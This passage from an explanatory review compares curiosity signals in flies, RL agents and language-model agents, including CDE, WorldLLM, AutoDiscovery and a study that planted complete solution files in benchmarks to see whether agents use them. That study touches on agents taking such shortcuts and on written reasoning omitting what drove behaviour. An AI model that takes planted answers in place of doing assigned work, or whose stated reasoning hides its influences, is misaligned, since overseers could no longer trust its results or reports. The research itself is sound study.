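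Nine of the 20 agents never turned, or turned in only one direction. They included those using random network distillation, disagreement and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. For the flies and four of the other agents, the table shows how accurately a statistical model could predict the direction of a coming turn, where 50% is chance:

| | From internal activity | From earlier movement | Left turns | Right turns |
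|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1,362 | 2,424 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 894 | 785 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 76 | 121 |
| γ-Progress | 60.3% | 72.4% | 10,320 | 295 |
| MAX | 50.0% | 92.2% | 4 | 18,486 |

The researchers judged DIAYN the best match. DIAYN is a skill-discovery method that rewards the agent for behaving in distinguishable ways, so it falls outside the collative variables. In both DIAYN and the flies, internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as movement did. Never Give Up came closer to the flies' actual percentages, but its internal activity added no information beyond its movements, and it rarely turned.

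DIAYN also reproduced the differences between individual flies. The agent used one skill throughout each run, and some skills produced a strong bias toward one direction, as seen in some flies. Much of this variety came from training, since an untrained version with the same arrangement varied far less.

The evidence about internal activity is weaker than it appears from the percentages. DIAYN's raw body-sensing input predicted turns with 79.1% accuracy, almost as well as its network did, so the network may hold little extra information about the future. The statistical model was tested on turns by the same flies it had learned from. Guessing each fly's more common direction would be right about 61% of the time, so some of the model's 66.5% accuracy could come from recognising the fly.

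Some of the flies' apparent preferences may also come from the experimental setup. The researchers who recorded the flies attribute part of the imbalance to how they mounted each fly on the ball.

Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, so another run could change the ranking. They also simplified some methods, including MAX, which in their version did not plan ahead, although planning is the main point of the original. Stopping the learning may have put curiosity signals at a further disadvantage, because an agent that moves on as it learns cannot move on once learning stops.

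### Matching an animal and designing an agent

A close match shows that a signal could produce the observed behaviour, but not that the animal computes that signal, because another signal might lead to the same choices. It is also weak evidence that the behaviour is worth copying. In the task with the random region, people resembled novelty seekers, but simulated agents that sought information gain lost interest in the randomness and found the goal sooner, so a designer who copied people there would reproduce their wasted clicks.

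Animals may also face computational limits that an artificial agent does not. A brain might use novelty because it takes less computation than information gain, especially since novelty seekers found the goal almost as quickly in the simulations. An agent with more computing power could use information gain instead.

An animal's behaviour may also make sense only as part of a group. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly keeps to one fairly fixed strategy, and that differences between flies let the population cover more ground. Nine flies are too few to test this hypothesis. If it is right, the same approach could suit a team of robots, but a robot exploring alone would have to switch between strategies.

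## What do curiosity signals measure in language-model agents?

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions, such as running a command, calling a tool or writing an answer. Researchers have adapted curiosity signals from robots and games to these agents. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, list four differences that make this hard:

- A game has well-defined states, such as screens or positions. A codebase or a body of research papers does not.
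- A robot or game player chooses from a fixed set of actions, while a language model can write anything.
- Most curious agents start out ignorant. A language model already knows a lot, so a correct prediction may come from its training and not from exploring.
- In a game, the agent predicts the next state. An agent told to investigate a dataset must first decide what is worth predicting.

The existing methods differ mainly in what they predict: the model's own words, the environment's response or the truth of a hypothesis.

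### Surprise at the model's own answers

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Models trained this way often settle too early on a few kinds of solution.

Dai and colleagues first tried hashed counts, which had worked in some Atari games. Most solutions fell into the same or neighbouring groups, so the counts could not distinguish one line of reasoning from another. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), therefore uses the average surprisal of the model's own answer:

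answer bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log π(oₜ | question, earlier tokens)

Here oₜ is the t-th of T tokens (words or parts of words), and π is the probability the model gave it. Dai and colleagues call this perplexity, although perplexity is strictly the exponential of this number. They add the bonus to the checker's reward r, with a cap:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × answer bonus)

The weight ω usually falls during training, α scales the bonus, and κ sets the cap. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, κ = 2 and α = 0.5:

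| Probability of each token | Answer bonus | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (confident) | 0.11 | 1.05 | −0.95 |
| 0.5 (hesitant) | 0.69 | 1.35 | −0.65 |

An unusual correct answer gets the highest total reward, and a confident wrong answer gets the lowest. Because of the cap, a wrong answer never gets a positive total here, however unusual it is.

CDE's other signal uses a "critic", a network that predicts from a partial answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, each trained on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model where the outputs disagreed. They prove that this disagreement estimates a count-based bonus in a simplified linear setting. In practice, the disagreement shrank during training and was larger on unfamiliar problems than on training problems.

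They tested the answer bonus with a training algorithm called GRPO, which has no critic, and the critic bonus with PPO, which has one. The model had 4 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of maths problems:

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with answer bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
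| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with 16 critic outputs | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

The gains are modest, since 2.5 points is less than one extra question on a 30-question AIME. The answer bonus raised the average only when its weight decreased over time. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then cut it abruptly.

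As a useful side effect, the answer bonus kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Under ordinary GRPO, this difference gradually disappeared.

The answer bonus measures how unusual an answer is for the model, not what the model has learned about anything outside itself. In the example of the three rooms with lamps, this would be like rewarding the agent for entering a room it rarely chooses, whether or not it looks at the lamp. Disagreement in the critic is closer to the earlier curiosity signals, because it reflects uncertainty about an outside checker's verdict.

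### Surprise at the environment

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, measure surprise at what happens after an action. Their system has three parts:

- The Statistician is a language model that estimates the probability of each result, given the state, the action and a list of written hypotheses.
- The Scientist is a language model that reads recent results and proposes better hypotheses. The system keeps a new list if it makes those results more probable, and occasionally keeps a worse one.
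- The Experimenter is a small neural network that chooses actions and learns from a curiosity reward.

The language models' weights never change, so everything the system learns about the environment is in the written hypotheses. In the test game, seeds need water to grow, small herbivores need a grown plant, and big herbivores need two. Levy and colleagues compared prediction error, measured as surprisal, with the absolute value of learning progress:

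learning progress = |log P(s′ | s, a, Hₜ) − log P(s′ | s, a, Hₜ₋₁)|

Here P is the Statistician's probability, Hₜ is the current list of hypotheses and Hₜ₋₁ the previous one. They also tried averaging learning progress within six types of event that they had defined by hand. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction throughout training, and 0 means the hypotheses did not help:

| Experimenter's reward | Moving | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
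|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Learning progress failed as a reward because it was nearly always zero. It can be positive only when the list of hypotheses has changed, and the share of proposals the system accepted fell from about 20% to 2%. With five proposals per round, a 2% acceptance rate changes the list in only about one round in ten. The Experimenter had almost no reward to learn from and ended up acting at random, mostly moving around.

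The game also suited prediction error. It has no randomness, so the agent could not get stuck on unpredictable noise (the "noisy TV" problem). The most complex events had longer descriptions that were harder for a language model to predict, so the reward led the Experimenter towards them. Levy and colleagues do not expect this in more complex environments. Their result is therefore weak evidence against learning progress as a goal, but it shows how hard progress is to measure when a model learns in rare jumps.

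The hypotheses were less useful than one would expect from the scores. With prediction error as the reward, the Statistician's top three predictions included the correct result 74% of the time for growing plants, but only 2% of the time for small herbivores. When the researchers reworded the game's messages, the Statistician got none of the growing events right. Many hypotheses were copied examples instead of general rules.

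### Shifts of belief after an experiment

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use a form of information gain to guide research. Their system receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis and scores it as follows:

1. It asks a language model n times whether the hypothesis is true. If k answers are yes, the prior belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The agent in the three rooms would form the same belief after seeing a lamp lit on k of n visits.
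2. It writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data.
3. It shows the model the results, asks n more times and adds the new answers to the old ones.
4. It measures the divergence between the two beliefs, but counts the finding as surprising only if the average belief has crossed 0.5.

Suppose eight of the model's ten answers are yes before the experiment, and only one of ten is yes afterwards. The average belief falls from 9/12 = 0.75 to 10/22 ≈ 0.45, so the finding is surprising, with a divergence of about 3.5 bits. If all ten later answers were yes, the average would rise to 0.86 and the finding would not count as surprising.

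The method treats repeated answers from one model as if they were independent observations. Asking the model 100 times instead of ten would make the belief look much more certain, although the model would have no more information than before.

The system arranges hypotheses in a tree and decides which to follow up by adding the share of surprising findings in a branch to a bonus that shrinks with each visit to that branch. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, it made 5–29% more surprising discoveries than other search methods. People with advanced degrees in science or technology also found 67% of these discoveries surprising, compared with 11% when the system searched by asking the model directly whether it was surprised.

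However, the system compared each result with a prior that ignored its earlier discoveries. In the three rooms, this would be like calculating the information gain from every visit as if it were the first, so the coin room would give 0.279 bits each time.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. The number of surprises among 200 hypotheses fell by 37%, from about 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but some new ones appeared. Human experts judged 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science to be largely implied by earlier findings, slightly smaller shares than the 37% drop.

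Rewarding the system for surprise relative to the updated beliefs barely changed how many such surprises it found. The system still picked at random from the untested hypotheses at each point in the tree. The researchers then made it skip hypotheses if earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief in them substantially, and favour novel ones, meaning those least similar to what it had tested. With these changes, it found 31% more surprises on average.

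*SENSEI* (2025) uses a vision-language model's prior knowledge to decide what is worth exploring. The model compares images by how interesting they are, and the system learns a reward from these comparisons. The agent goes to interesting states, then tries actions whose results its world model is uncertain about. In both test environments, it earned more task reward while exploring than Plan2Explore, which seeks only uncertainty. The learned reward can keep an agent away from things that are uncertain but pointless. However, it does not depend on what the agent has already learned, so the agent needs the uncertainty reward to push it to move on.

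### Measuring learning from the prompt

A language model can improve its predictions by using examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is known as in-context learning. It suggests a cheap way to measure what an observation taught the model, which is to remove the observation from the prompt and see how much worse the later predictions become. Elmoznino and colleagues turn this into a reward for an observation sₜ:

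reward = Σ [log ρ(later observation | history) − log ρ(later observation | history without sₜ)]

Here ρ is the model's predicted probability, and the sum runs over all later observations in the episode. In the new room, the true expected information gain from the first visit is 0.279 bits. If the agent then returns to the same room, the average reward for that first visit is:

| Number of later visits | Average reward |
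|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 0.22 bits |
| 100 | 0.27 bits |

The reward is too low when the sequence is short, because the first visit has few later predictions to improve, but it approaches the true value as the sequence grows. One-step learning progress is too high, at 0.415 bits for the same visit. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, on average, the true gain lies between these two measures whenever each result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown rules. This condition holds in many scientific experiments, where one trial does not affect the next.

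The guarantee fails when results also depend on the current state. Suppose a lamp stays in the same state between visits 90% of the time, and the agent already knows this. The agent earns about 0.53 bits for first seeing the lamp, because that helps it predict the lamp's state at the next visit, but it learns nothing new about how the lamp works. A longer sequence doesn't remove this error.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no formula based on finitely many predictions works in every such environment. For any such formula, they construct two environments in which all its predictions have the same effect on the average reward, but the information gain differs. In the lamp example, the prediction for the next visit does not distinguish the coin room from the new room, but the chance of two lit lamps in a row does, because it is about 1/4 in the coin room and 1/3 in the new room. However,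 other pairs of beliefs would agree on both predictions.

The reward worked well in experiments without this dependence on the state. One used Alchemy, a game in which the agent has to discover how potions transform stones. When one type of stone gave random results, agents using surprisal did worse than agents acting randomly, as in Mastermind, and agents using the new reward learned the most.

The predictors in these experiments were sequence models trained on examples from the same kind of environment. A general language model may work less well. Elmoznino and colleagues note that such models are often poorly calibrated, so their probabilities may not match a Bayesian learner's beliefs. The finite context window also limits how long the agent can keep learning this way.

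### Agents that ignore what they find

A curiosity signal can lead an agent to useful information, but the agent still has to use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do, by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, it was a command described on the help page as returning the complete solution.

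The main comparison covered three models:

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues say that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. To check for other explanations, they had a language model read the reasoning of agents that had seen a solution but never used it. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and on SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96% of these agents never mentioned the solution. The agents could use the solution, however. On Terminal-Bench, telling one model to find and run the solution file raised its success rate from 56% to 82%.

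Several design choices affected how often agents investigated:

- More reasoning helped. On Terminal-Bench, the rate rose from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest.
- Instructions helped. A prompt to investigate every file raised the rate from 23% to 37%, and also gave the best success rate on the original tasks.
- An extra editing tool made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen, although it improved their success on the tasks.
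- Narrow training hurt. Over ten attempts at an AppWorld task, a model trained only on AppWorld used the solution at least once 27% of the time, compared with 42% for a model trained on more varied tasks.

The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to make use of unexpected information, but none raised the rate.

An agent may be right to ignore a planted answer, since a developer may want it to solve the task honestly. Few agents gave this as a reason, but an agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its behavior. The study also tested only a few models and none of the strongest closed ones. It measured how agents respond to useful information, not whether they found it surprising, so it does not show which curiosity signal would help.

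### Is varied sampling curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" and not curiously. Developers can vary an agent's behaviour by making its word choices more random, generating many answers or searching a tree of possible steps. These methods change which outputs the agent samples, but they do not improve its model of the environment. The paper proposes reserving the word "curiosity" for agents that meet four commitments, each with a behavioural test:

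| Commitment | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment responds to actions | Ask for a prediction before an action and compare it with the result |
| Improve the predictions from current observations | Check that errors on unseen responses fall by more than in an agent without those observations |
| Choose actions for what they will teach | Offer actions of similar task value. The agent should prefer the informative one, but not once its curiosity signal is removed |
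| Keep the improvement beyond the context window | Clear the context. Accuracy should survive if the agent's stored state remains, but not if that is wiped too |

A fifth commitment, choosing what to investigate, applies only to open-ended curiosity and has no test yet.

By this standard, CDE's answer bonus fails the first commitment because it concerns the model's own output. Voyager, an agent that stores useful pieces of code as skills, has a lasting memory but does not choose actions to improve its predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues present WorldLLM as an example of the first four commitments, and SENSEI and AutoDiscovery as systems whose actions depend on what they expect to learn. None fully meets the fifth, because people still supply the environment, the dataset or the sense of what is interesting. AutoDiscovery's original version may not meet the second commitment either, since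 its prior beliefs did not reflect earlier discoveries.

The paper considers three replies:

- In-context learning already improves predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it can meet the first two commitments, but say that it does not by itself make the agent seek informative actions, and that the improvement disappears with the context.
- Agents with tools already interact with their environment. The paper answers that interaction is not enough, and cites Engländer and colleagues. But an agent can improve its predictions and still fail to act on them, so that study does not settle the point.
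- Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that these changes usually happen between episodes, too late to guide the next action.

The distinction between varied output and learning about the environment is useful, but the proposed definition is narrow. Visit counts and random network distillation do not predict how the environment responds to actions, so they would not meet the first commitment. The definition would therefore exclude some of the most successful exploration bonuses in games, as well as novelty, one of Berlyne's main variables. An agent that investigated carefully all day and then lost its memory would not meet the fourth commitment.

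The claim about current agents also goes further than the evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, the absence of demonstrated curiosity doesn't show that the model lacks it. They propose the behavioural tests for such cases but report no results from them.
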